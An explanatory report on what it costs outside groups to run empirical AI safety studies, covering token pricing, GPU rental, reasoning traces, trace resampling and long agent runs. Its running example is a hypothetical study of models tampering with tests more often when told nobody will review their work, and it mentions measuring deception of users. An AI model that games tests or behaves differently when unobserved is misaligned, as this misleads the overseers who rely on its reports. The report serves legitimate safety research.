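# The inference cost of studying reasoning models and long-running AI agents outside frontier labs

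## What does an outside study of an AI model pay for?

Empirical AI safety research studies how AI models behave by running them and counting what they do. To measure how often a model deceives its user or cheats on a programming task, a researcher repeatedly puts it in a situation where it could do so and reports the rate. Some of this work happens inside the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. University teams, nonprofits, government institutes and individuals outside those companies do the rest. These outside groups usually have to pay for their runs. This expense is the inference cost, which is the cost of running a trained model rather than training it.

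### A small study from start to finish

Suppose a group wants to know whether models cheat more when they are told that nobody will review their work. It picks two models and writes 50 programming tasks, each of which a model can pass honestly or by tampering with the tests. The group tests both models on every task under two conditions, telling them in one that a person will review the work and in the other that nobody will. A run is one attempt by one model at one task, from start to finish. Because a model's output varies even when the instructions are identical, the group runs each combination of model, task and condition ten times, a practice called repeated sampling, for a total of 2,000 runs.

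In the simplest kind of run, the model reads the task and writes a reply. A reasoning model writes out its working, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. An agent takes many steps, using tools and reading their results, and runs inside a scaffold, the software that provides its tools and manages its steps. A study can use the same design for all three, but the price of a run varies enormously.

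Someone then has to decide which of the 2,000 runs contain cheating. Reading them all by hand would take weeks, so the group uses a judge, a second model that grades or classifies the output of the first.

Suppose the first model cheats in 60 of its 500 watched runs (12%) and 90 of its 500 unwatched ones (18%). Another thousand runs would give slightly different numbers, so the group reports a confidence interval with the difference of six percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. If the runs are treated as independent, the interval here is about 1.6 to 10.4 points. It excludes zero, which is decent evidence that being unwatched matters. If the group had run every combination only once, it might have seen 6 cheats in 50 watched runs and 9 in 50 unwatched ones. The percentages would be the same, but the interval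 would run from about −8 to +20 points, so the group would have learned almost nothing about whether being unwatched matters.

Researchers can estimate that risk before spending money by calculating the study's statistical power, which is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the true rates are 12% and 18%, 500 runs per condition give a power of roughly 76%, slightly below the 80% that researchers usually aim for. With 50 runs per condition, the power is about 13%.

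### The cost equation

The bill for a study of this kind follows from one multiplication:

total cost = models × conditions × tasks × repeats × (cost per run + cost of grading a run)

Even when each of the first four terms is modest, their product can be large. *VLURes* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, tested ten models on eight tasks in four languages, under four prompt settings, on 1,000 items. That comes to 1,280,000 outputs without any repeats. A judge model read and graded each one, at an estimated total cost of $1,191, or less than a tenth of a cent per output. Nearly all of that paid for what the judge read, since its verdicts were short.

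Grading can cost more than running the model being tested, so a budget that omits it can be far too low. PaperBench is an OpenAI benchmark in which agents try to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives a cost of $400 for one attempt at one paper with OpenAI's o1 model, plus $66 for grading by the smaller o3-mini. Grading with o1 itself would cost about $830, roughly twice as much as the attempt. *MedHELM* (2025), a suite of 35 medical benchmarks, counted the cost of running its nine models separately from the cost of the jury of models that graded them. Together, these costs came to at most $11,739, assuming every reply ran to its maximum length.

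### Paying by the token

An outside group can pay for the runs in two ways. The first is to send requests to the company that hosts the model, through its application programming interface (API), and pay a list price. The unit of sale is the token, the piece of text that a model reads or writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. Companies quote one price per million input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher one per million output tokens, which it writes. As OpenAI explains its own billing, the charge is each category of token multiplied by its rate, added up, with a cheaper rate for input that the system has recently processed and stored. Leaving that discount aside:

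cost per run = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Reasoning tokens count as output. *Building Large-Scale English-Romanian Literary Translation Resources with Open Models* (2025) adds hidden reasoning tokens to the visible ones in its version of the formula, and the output price in Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* includes reasoning tokens, which Google calls thinking tokens.

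The table gives standard prices from Google's list, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The last column shows the cost of a run with 5,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8 | $40 | $0.12 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8 | $40 | $0.12 |
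| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | $4 | $20 | $0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | $2 | $10 | $0.03 |

If the two models in the cheating study are GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, each run costs 12 cents. Using GPT-6.2 Sol as the judge adds 2 cents per run, assuming it reads 7,500 tokens (the task, the reply and the grading instructions) and writes 500. The study would then cost 2 × 2 × 50 × 10 × ($0.12 + $0.02) = $280. The single-repeat version, which has 13% power, would cost $28.

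A graduate student could afford either sum, and real studies of this type can cost even less. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional content sways the decisions that models make under fixed rules. Its main experiment made 16,564 calls to eight models and cost $5.35, half of which went to Claude Haiku 4.5. Further experiments cost about $45, partly because some models returned answers in the wrong format and the calls had to be repeated. The paper concludes that rigorous evaluation doesn't need a large compute budget. That is true for its own design, and would be true with stronger models too. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the same 9.4 million tokens would cost between $75 and $376, depending on the split between input and output. But these low costs depend on short calls, which averaged fewer than 600 tokens each.

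Longer runs quickly raise the cost. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) reported the cost of runs on a benchmark where closed models worked for 8 to 39 minutes on average. A run cost $0.61 with GPT-6.1 Sol, $1.89 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $4.41 with Claude Opus 5.5. At the Opus price, the 2,000 runs of the cheating study would cost $8,820 before any grading.

List prices can also change during a study. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* gives a promotional rate for Gemini 4 Carbon of $2 and $10 through 30 November 2026, and double that from 1 December. A group that budgeted at the November rate and started its runs in December could afford only half the sample it had planned. Anthropic, by contrast, charges a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1.

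### Renting the hardware

The second way to pay is to rent graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the computing, and run the model on them. This is possible only for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The group pays by the hour, so its cost per token is the hourly price divided by the number of tokens produced in an hour. For example, eight GPUs at $2.50 an hour each cost $20 an hour. If together they produce 5,000 tokens a second, or 18 million an hour, the cost is about $1.11 per million tokens.

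The $2.50 an hour that Hugging Face assumes for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, is now a little low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a mid-October rate of $2.74 from an index of actual transactions, and a median advertised rate of $3.53. At those rates, the example costs $1.22 or $1.57 per million tokens. Newer chips rent for far more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, so it must produce roughly three times as many tokens as an H100 to match the H100's cost per token. Some researchers have access to cheaper machines. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) ran part of its work on a local cluster at $0.90 per GPU-hour, and warns that anyone replicating it may have to pay a market rate of about $3.48.

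The number of tokens a GPU processes per hour matters more than the rent, and it varies much more widely. It depends on the size of the model, how much of the work is reading input (which is faster than writing output), and how many requests the GPU handles at once. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) measured a very small model (0.8 billion parameters) giving mostly short replies to longer prompts. One GPU, rented at $6.88 an hour, processed 126 million input and output tokens an hour, at about 5 cents per million. *Humains-Junior* (2025) served a model of 3.8 billion parameters to one user at a time, on an older chip at $3.67 an hour. At 45 tokens a second, this cost more than $22 per million tokens, over half of what OpenAI charges for the output of GPT-6.2 Astra. Handling 8 to 16 requests at once reduced the cost to about $2 per million.

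Renting GPUs suits a group that can send hundreds of runs at once and keep the chips busy. A group that stops to debug its scaffold still pays for the idle GPUs, but it would pay nothing for that time if it were buying tokens from an API at list price. Renting doesn't help a group study a closed model such as Claude or GPT.

### What the lab pays for the same run

An outsider studying a model pays the list price, which includes the seller's margin, while a lab studying its own model pays the cost of serving it. The size of that margin is hard to establish for a given closed model, but there is indirect evidence.

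For open-weight models, the markup over the cost of computing looks modest. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) modelled the cost of serving two of Meta's Llama 3 models on rented H100s and compared it with 2024 prices. Hosting companies appeared to charge less than twice what the GPUs cost them. But those companies can undercut one another because they all sell the same weights, and the developer of a closed model doesn't face that competition.

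For closed models, the best clue comes from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against $5.6 billion in compute costs, or about 48 cents of computing for every dollar of sales. Two quarters earlier, revenue had not covered compute costs. These figures are for the whole company and combine subscriptions with API sales. If the $5.6 billion includes any training, the cost of serving is lower still. A reasonable guess is that prices are about twice the cost of serving, though the gap could be a good deal larger for a particular model.

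If that guess is right, the $280 study would cost the lab about $140. The lab's advantage shrinks when computing capacity is scarce, because a GPU running safety research can't serve paying customers.

### When evaluation stopped being cheap

For most of the history of machine learning, few people worried about such sums because, as Hugging Face describes it, training was expensive and evaluation was cheap. Evaluation still looks negligible to a lab that spends $50 million or more on training a model. An outside group never trains the model, so that comparison is irrelevant to its budget.

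The bills were already substantial in 2022, when *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models on 42 scenarios. The study used 12 billion tokens, $38,001 in API fees and about 19,500 GPU-hours. Fees per model ranged from $85 for OpenAI's code-cushman-001 to $10,926 for AI21 Labs' J1-Jumbo, and the open models took between 540 and 4,200 GPU-hours each. However, code-cushman-001 was run on only about a tenth as many queries as J1-Jumbo. The lowest fee for a model run on the full number of queries was $168.

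HELM also contains an early example of a budget limiting sample size, in a test of how readily models reproduce copyrighted text from their training data. Liang and colleagues say that the right way to look for such worst-case behaviour is to draw many completions from the same prompt. Their token credits allowed only one per prompt, and they warned that the results "may be underpowered".

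## Why does a reasoning model cost more to study?

The cheating study costs $280 if every reply is 2,000 tokens long. With a reasoning model, the group also pays for the trace. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), which tested models on hard questions in science, mathematics and programming, traces were typically between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens long. At $40 per million output tokens, a trace of that length adds between $0.20 and $1.20 to a run that would otherwise cost $0.12. The same 2,000 runs, with grading, would then cost between $680 and $2,680.

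Providers bill the reasoning trace as output, which cost four to eight times as much as input for the eight models that Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026). Over nearly 12,000 questions, reasoning accounted for $626 of the $643 bill for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and $605 of the $768 bill for Claude Opus 4.6.

### From o1 to GPT-6 Astra

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, published early figures in 2025. According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 generated more than 44 million tokens on seven benchmarks and cost $2,767 to test. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that writes no reasoning trace, generated about 5.5 million tokens and cost $109. So o1 generated eight times as many tokens but cost 25 times as much, because each token was also more expensive. Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200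 testing 12 reasoning models and less than half that testing more than 80 non-reasoning models.

Artificial Analysis now runs the Intelligence Index, which in September 2026 combined ten benchmarks, several of which consisted of agent tasks. In late November, the company's *GPT-6 Astra* put that model's cost at $6.24 per task with the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons, at its highest. GPT-6 Astra wrote 54.3 million output tokens over the whole index. At $50 per million, those tokens alone cost about $2,700, nearly as much as all of o1's tests. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra had already replaced GPT-6 Astra, at token prices a fifth lower.

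The cost of a complete run of the index is also public for some models. In late 2025, *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reported $859 for GPT-5.1, $1,201 for Gemini 3 Pro and $1,498 for Claude Opus 4.5. In June 2026, The Decoder reported $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $9,940 for Claude Fable 5. The June figures are probably too high, because they seem to predate 16 June, when Artificial Analysis (2026) began to account for the lower price of cached input.

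These numbers can't be read as a trend, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing its tests with harder ones. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the cost of Claude Fable 5.1 at $3.76 per task. Later that month, it measured $7.63 on a new version of the index, although Anthropic had not changed the model's price. The cheapest model mentioned for that version, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, cost $0.18 per task.

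### Effort settings

The effort setting alone can change the bill severalfold. The table gives the November results for GPT-6 Astra. The last column is the cost of output tokens only, at $50 per million.

| Effort | Index score | Minutes per task | Output tokens | Cost of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 10.3 million | $515 |
| Medium (default) | 52 | 6.6 | 18.2 million | $910 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 25.6 million | $1,280 |
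| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 | 32.3 million | $1,615 |
| Max | 57 | 19.2 | 54.3 million | $2,715 |

Going from high to max effort doubled the output and raised the score by two points. Low effort cut the output cost by four fifths but lowered the score by 14 points, so a safety study at low effort is in effect a study of a weaker model. The range in output was wider still for Claude Fable 5.1, for which Artificial Analysis counted 13.1 million output tokens at low effort and 143.7 million at max.

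Default reasoning effort differs between models. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models default to medium effort, while Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 default to high. A comparison of a GPT-5.6 model with either Claude model at default settings is therefore also a comparison of two effort levels. Researchers using Fable 5 could not avoid paying for reasoning, because a request to turn it off returned an error.

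Moon also ran Sonnet 5 on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model attempted each problem five times with effort set to high and five times with the setting left out. According to Anthropic's documentation, the two requests are equivalent, but calls cost 8.0 cents with the explicit setting and 7.0 cents without it (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.2 to 2.0 cents). Accuracy did not detectably differ, at 92.7% with the setting and 91.3% without it. The cost difference is modest and has no obvious cause, but it is a good reason to set the effort explicitly and report it.

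### Why price lists mislead

A group on a tight budget might look for the model with the lowest token prices. Chen and colleagues tested how well that works by comparing every pair of their eight models on each of a range of tasks. They checked whether the model with the lower list price, calculated as the input price plus the output price, also had the lower bill.

Models with lower list prices often cost more to run. In the first version of their paper, from March 2026, Chen and colleagues found that the nominally cheaper model cost more in 21.8% of 252 comparisons. In the May 2026 revision, which covers 12 tasks, including some for agents, the share was 32%. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below that of GPT-5.4, but running it on all the tasks cost 38% more.

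The most extreme reversal in the paper is 28-fold. In the March version, it is between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Gemini had the lower list price but cost $219, against $8 for Haiku. The comparison is slightly unfair because Haiku was running without extended reasoning, so the gap mostly reflects the price of reasoning rather than differences between reasoning models. When the paper compares two models that both reasoned, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, on the same test, the one with the lower list price cost 6.2 times as much.

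Reasoning models cost more to study mainly because their traces are long. On one AIME problem about a lottery, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both found the right answer by much the same method and gave visible replies of almost equal length, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini used 11,749. To measure the overall effect of such differences, Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill without charging for reasoning tokens. The average number of reversals per task, in which the model with the lower listed price costs more to run, fell from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28 pairs of models. The revised version of their paper adds a second cause for agents, the number of steps a model takes.

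Moon points out a weakness in the design, which is that each model ran at only one reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 was on high effort and GPT-5 Mini on medium, while the Gemini models had no adjustable budget. Effort can change output fivefold or more within one model, so different settings would have reversed different pairs, and the 32% applies only to those eight configurations. But the general point holds for newer models. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same list prices and the same score on the Intelligence Index, but Artificial Analysis found that Fable cost $7.63 per task and Astra $3.26.

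Costs also vary widely between calls to the same model. When Moon gave the 30 AIME problems to Claude Fable 5, once each, the median call cost $0.10, the mean was $0.22, and the most expensive call cost $1.99. A study's total depends on the mean, so a group that budgeted from the median would have run out of money about halfway through. Even after all 30 calls, the 95% interval for the mean ran from $0.11 to $0.37.

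Some of this variation occurs between runs of the same problem. Chen and colleagues ran AIME problems six times each on three models. On average, the longest trace for a problem had 2.6 times as many tokens as the shortest, and in the worst case 9.7 times. They conclude that nobody can accurately predict the cost of a single query. That matters less for a study with thousands of runs, where chance differences between repeats largely cancel out. A group needs a good estimate of the mean cost on its own tasks, and the only reliable way to get one is a pilot that covers plenty of different tasks at the effort setting the study will use.

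### Longer traces from open-weight models

Open-weight models usually have low token prices, but many write long traces. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models on the same questions. On simple factual questions, such as the capital of Australia, the least efficient used about ten times as many. At July 2025 prices, this sometimes made the open-weight model more expensive per question despite its lower price per token.

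This test was small, with five factual questions, six mathematics problems and a handful of logic puzzles, and the models are now old. One open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was an exception and used some of the fewest tokens of all. On a problem about apple trees it averaged 268 reasoning tokens, while DeepSeek's R1 averaged 3,104. Long traces therefore seem to result from how a developer trains a model, much more than from whether it publishes the weights. Nous Research suggests that closed developers have shortened their traces to save on inference.

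More recent evidence is mixed. *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models is Shaped by Human Language* (2026) found that the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B wrote 4.1 times as much reasoning text as Qwen 3.6 27B, a model of the same size, on the same tasks. A group that switched to the newer model on the same budget could afford about a quarter as many runs. But low prices can more than make up for long traces. On the September index, the open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash matched the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at $0.25 per task, compared with $1.40 for Terra.

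### Resampling a trace

Many safety researchers want to study the trace itself. If a model deceives a user, they would like to know which step of its reasoning led there. Reading the trace can't settle this, because the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer. Resampling tests the influence of each step by experiment:

1. Run the model once and split its trace into sentences.
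2. Cut the trace just before one of the sentences and let the model continue from there to a final answer. Do this many times, say 100. The model will often write something different at the cut and may end up elsewhere.
3. Cut the trace just after the same sentence and let the model continue another 100 times.
4. Compare the two sets of answers.

If 30% of the continuations from before the sentence reach the right answer and 80% of those from after it do, the sentence had a large effect on the outcome. If both figures are 50%, it probably had very little. The batch from after one sentence is also the batch from before the next, so each additional sentence needs only one new batch of 100.

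Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, define the importance of a sentence as

importance = D(answers without the sentence ‖ answers with the sentence)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. For the "without" set, they count only continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning. If the model merely rephrased the sentence, the continuation reveals nothing about what would have happened in its absence.

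The cost comes from having to write out the rest of the trace every time. Take a trace of 10,000 tokens in 100 sentences. On average, 5,000 tokens remain after a cut, so one trace requires

100 sentences × 100 continuations × 5,000 tokens = 50 million output tokens

The continuations total about 50 million output tokens, nearly as many as GPT-6 Astra wrote for the entire Intelligence Index at max effort. At the output prices listed in *Reasoning Shift*, they would cost $78 with the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B ($1.56 per million tokens) or $125 with Kimi K2 Thinking ($2.50 per million). With Claude Fable 5.2, for which Anthropic charges $40 per million, they would cost $2,000. The model also has to read the earlier part of the trace before each continuation, which adds about 50 million input tokens. At full input prices, those add $10 for Qwen, $30 for Kimi and $400 for Fable, though Fable's discount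 for cached input could reduce the $400 to about $10.

Longer traces raise the cost twice over, because there are more sentences to test and more text to write after each cut. If K is the number of continuations per sentence, L the length of the trace in tokens and s the average length of a sentence, then

output tokens ≈ K × (L ÷ s) × (L ÷ 2)

Doubling the length of a trace quadruples the cost of resampling it. The roughly fourfold increase in length from Qwen 3.6 to Qwen 3.8 would make resampling about 17 times as expensive. Real traces also have shorter sentences than the example, which raises the cost further. Sentences in *Thought Anchors* averaged 29 tokens, and at that length, resampling a 30,000-token trace would take about 1.5 billion output tokens, or $2,400 at Qwen3.5-27B's price.

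Bogdan and colleagues kept the cost down by using short traces from a small model. They did the work in MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, and their main model was DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with 14 billion parameters. They first ran it ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems to find those it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. If a model always gives the same answer, no sentence can appear to make a difference. They chose ten problems and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, and the team generated 100 continuations per sentence. They also applied their methods to some other reasoning models.

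That comes to about 288,000 continuations for the main model. If each was about as long as the text it replaced, they totaled around 600 million output tokens, which would cost about $950 at Qwen3.5-27B's price and $24,000 at Fable 5.2's. A small group can afford $950. But all the continuations come from ten mathematics problems, and the authors call the work preliminary.

Sampling full continuations of a reasoning trace costs more than interrupting it and making the model answer at once, but it can reveal important steps that forced answers miss. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was initially heading for 20, which is wrong, and its chance of finishing with the correct answer, 19, fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12. The chance rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing an answer there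 takes only a few tokens per sample, but it doesn't show that sentence 13 matters, because the model hasn't yet done the calculation that the sentence leads to. Across the whole set of traces, forced answers made calculations look like the most influential steps, whereas full continuations pointed to sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step.

Bogdan and colleagues also tried two methods that require generating far less new text. One measures how much attention later sentences pay to an earlier one, and the other blocks that attention and records what changes. Both methods' results had rank correlations of about 0.2 with those from resampling. They reasonably take this as a sign that the methods detect real influence, since each measures a different aspect of it and resampling is itself noisy. But a correlation of 0.2 is much too weak for either method to replace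 resampling on a particular trace.

### Hidden traces

For most closed models, an outside group can't do a study that needs the raw reasoning trace at any price. Many companies withhold the trace and return only a summary written by a smaller model. Nous Research attributes this to competition, because a rival could train its own model on the traces.

The paper compared the number of characters each model returned with the number of tokens billed, to find out how much text companies were holding back. Open-weight models returned 3 to 3.4 characters per token, which is normal for complete text. Gemini models returned about one. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, apart from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, returned 0.3, and their visible text didn't get longer as the reasoning did. Customers were paying for the whole reasoning trace but receiving only a short summary. Billed output was a safer measure than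 the separate counts of reasoning tokens, which were not always reliable. For Claude models, the separate count gave the length of the summary, and for some other models it exceeded the total for the whole response.

A summary of the trace may be enough for a study that only counts how often a model cheats, but resampling requires the trace's exact words and a way to make the model continue from a chosen point in it. A researcher has both with an open-weight model, and methods that measure attention inside the network need the weights anyway. So the $2,000 price for resampling a Fable 5.2 trace is hypothetical wherever the company hides the raw text.

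Outside groups therefore do this work on open-weight models, which tend to be weaker than the best closed ones. On the September index, the third-strongest open-weight model scored 42, while Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53. The model studied in *Thought Anchors* was much smaller than any of these. Planning sentences may be just as influential in a frontier model's reasoning, but only the company with the raw traces can test this.

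## Why do long agent runs cost so much?

An agent's cost comes mostly from the text sent to the model, rather than the text the model generates, which accounts for most of a reasoning model's cost. A language model retains nothing between requests, so each time the agent runs a command, the scaffold has to resend the whole conversation, including the instructions, the earlier steps, and every file and error message so far, along with the latest result. The group pays for all of this as input at every step.

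### Rereading the history

Suppose that each step adds t tokens to the conversation, counting both the model's own text and the output of its tools. The model processes t tokens at the first step, 2t at the second and Kt at step K. Over a run of K steps, that makes

input tokens = t + 2t + … + Kt = t × K(K + 1) ÷ 2

A run of 200 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens, processes 20.1 million tokens in total, although only 0.2 million of them are new. A run twice as long processes 80.2 million, about four times as many. These totals exclude the fixed instructions and tool descriptions at the start of every request. If those take up 10,000 tokens, they add another 2 million over 200 steps.

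Input also makes up nearly all the tokens in real runs. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold on 20 large software tasks, such as building a C compiler, with five runs per task. Over the 1,300 runs, the models processed 36.3 billion input tokens and wrote 193 million, about 0.5% of the total. The share in the example is similar, at 0.3%, if the model writes 300 of the 1,000 new tokens at each step. Shorter agent tasks also use many tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had agents fix reported bugs in real software, and the average task used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-reply question about code.

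Token use depends heavily on the scaffold. In the runs by Desai and colleagues, GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens in Terminus 2, an open-source scaffold, and 4.8 million in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 used a median of 4.4 million in Terminus 2 and 21.9 million in Anthropic's Claude Code. A group that changes its scaffold mid-project therefore needs a new budget, even if it keeps the same model.

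Cost also varies between runs of the same task by the same agent. Bai and colleagues ran each task four times per model, and the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The expensive runs viewed and edited the same files repeatedly more often, so some of the extra money paid for repeated work. Repetition was also common in SWE-Marathon, where 32% of the tool calls in Terminus 2 exactly repeated an earlier call in the same run.

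### Prompt caching

Most of the rereading is repeated work, since each request begins with the same text as the one before. Prompt caching lets the company that hosts the model skip that work. It stores the intermediate results of processing the text, and if the next request starts with the same text, the model continues from there. The group pays the normal input price or slightly more when the text first goes in (a cache write), and much less each time the model rereads it (a cache read). For a run of K steps,

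input cost = t × K × write price + t × K(K − 1) ÷ 2 × read price

The table applies this to the 200-step example, using the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's listed rates for GPT-6 Astra. Prices are per million tokens and exclude output.

| Model | Input | Cache write | Cache read | Example without caching | Example with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 | $6.25 | $0.50 | $101 | $11 |
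| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $5 | $0.20 | $80 | $5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $10 | $0.20 | $161 | $6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $12.50 | $1 | $201 | $22 |

For most models, a cache read still costs a tenth of the input price, but for Fable 5.2 it now costs a fortieth. Fable's input price is double that of Opus 5.5, but with caching the example costs only a dollar more on Fable. This is another way a list of input and output prices can mislead a group choosing a model.

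Caching makes rereading cheaper, but the cost still grows with roughly the square of the number of steps. Doubling the example run to 400 steps raises the cost with Opus 4.8 from $11 to $42. With GPT-6 Astra, it rises more steeply, from $22 to $129, because OpenAI doubles its input and cache prices for any request longer than 272,000 tokens.

Bai and colleagues found that cache reads made up the largest part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost at every stage of a task, even though each output token costs far more than each token read from cache. That may no longer hold for the newest models. If the model in the example writes 300 tokens per step, cache reads make up 78% of the total cost at Opus 4.8's prices but just under half at Fable 5.2's.

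In practice, caching saves less than the 89% in the Opus 4.8 example. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of running research agents with and without caching, over 40 sessions per condition. The agents had a web search tool and 10,000 tokens of instructions. Caching saved 80% with GPT-5.2 and 79% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 46% with GPT-4o and 41% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Caching the instructions alone saved about as much as caching everything, because the instructions were long compared with the rest of the conversation. In a run of hundreds of steps, caching the conversation history matters much more.

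### Losing the discount

The discount applies only if the start of the new request matches the stored text exactly. If one character changes, the model has to process everything after it again. A scaffold that puts the current time at the top of its instructions therefore loses the discount at every step.

Caching faults are easy to miss because the agent still works normally. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 120 caching faults that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents. Of these, 108 produced no error message, only a higher bill and slower replies. One agent reassembled its instructions at every turn, which raised costs by about 75%. In 23 of the 120 cases, caching worked but the software miscounted the cached tokens or displayed them wrongly. Checking the model provider's bill after a pilot is therefore safer than trusting the scaffold's own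 cost counter.

The stored text also expires. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, it lasts five minutes by default, and each use renews it. The five minutes begin when a request starts, so if a model spends four minutes writing a reply, the tool has only about one minute to run before the text expires. Compiling a large program or training a small model often takes longer than that.

If every step of the example missed the five-minute limit, each step would write the whole history to the cache again, and the input would cost $126 at Opus 4.8's prices, more than with no caching at all. Anthropic will keep the text for an hour at a higher write price, which would bring the cost down to about $12. For a group whose agents use slow tools, the extra dollar is almost certainly worth paying.

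A token count alone doesn't determine the cost of a run, because cache reads are priced much lower than ordinary input. In *RoboARC* (2026), a benchmark of physical puzzles for robots, the median run with Claude Opus 5.5 used 21 million tokens in one of the two settings. Those tokens would cost $4 if they were all cache reads and $84 if they were all ordinary input.

### Compaction

Even with caching, a run can't keep adding to its history forever, because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is a million tokens for most current Claude models. Compaction, described in Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, gets around the limit by replacing the older turns of the conversation with a summary written by the model. The agent then continues from there.

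Compaction also ends the quadratic growth. If the scaffold compacts the history whenever it reaches C tokens, and the summary is s tokens long, the model reads about (C + s) ÷ 2 tokens per step on average. So for a long run,

input tokens ≈ K × (C + s) ÷ 2

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, set the compaction threshold at 130,000 tokens in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026). With that threshold and summaries of 10,000 tokens, a run of 2,000 steps would process about 140 million input tokens. This would cost just under $90 with caching at Opus 4.8's prices, including the summaries. Without compaction, the same run would process 2 billion tokens and cost about $1,000, if a model with a large enough context window existed.

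This saving carries a risk, because a summary can omit something the agent needs later. In tests by Desai and colleagues, none of the 71 scored runs in which Terminus 2 used its summariser passed, compared with 8.9% of the runs in which it didn't. This is weak evidence against compaction, because only long runs need a summary, and long runs are often going badly already. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives a better reason for caution. On four open-ended benchmarks, agents that had been through a few compactions gained no more from extra tokens than they would have from starting again several times and keeping the best attempt.

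### Longer tasks need more tokens

How long will a run be? AISI has found a rough answer in the time a skilled person would need for the same task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* covers 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. For each task, AISI took the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it and compared that number with the human time. The relationship is a power law:

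tokens needed ≈ a × (human time)^b, with b between roughly 0.7 and 1.0

Here a is a constant that sets the overall level. Doubling the human time multiplies the tokens by 1.6 to 2. In round numbers, AISI estimates that a minute's work takes thousands of tokens, an hour's takes millions and a week's takes billions.

Those round numbers rise faster than the fitted exponent implies. If an hour's work takes 5 million tokens and b is 1.0, a 40-hour week takes 200 million, or fewer if b is smaller. The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber exercises, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. At that rate, a 40-hour week would need about 60 million. But AISI also cites a model that used up to a billion tokens on programming work that would have taken a person weeks. A group planning a study with week-long tasks should probably allow for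 anywhere from tens of millions to more than a billion tokens per run.

The exponent is no higher than 1, even though the cost of rereading grows with the square of the number of steps. One likely reason is compaction, which makes this growth linear. Another possible reason is that agents do more in each step of a longer task. The data could also understate the exponent, because they include only tasks that some agent solved. They leave out tasks that needed more tokens than the agents had, and those are likely to be the longest.

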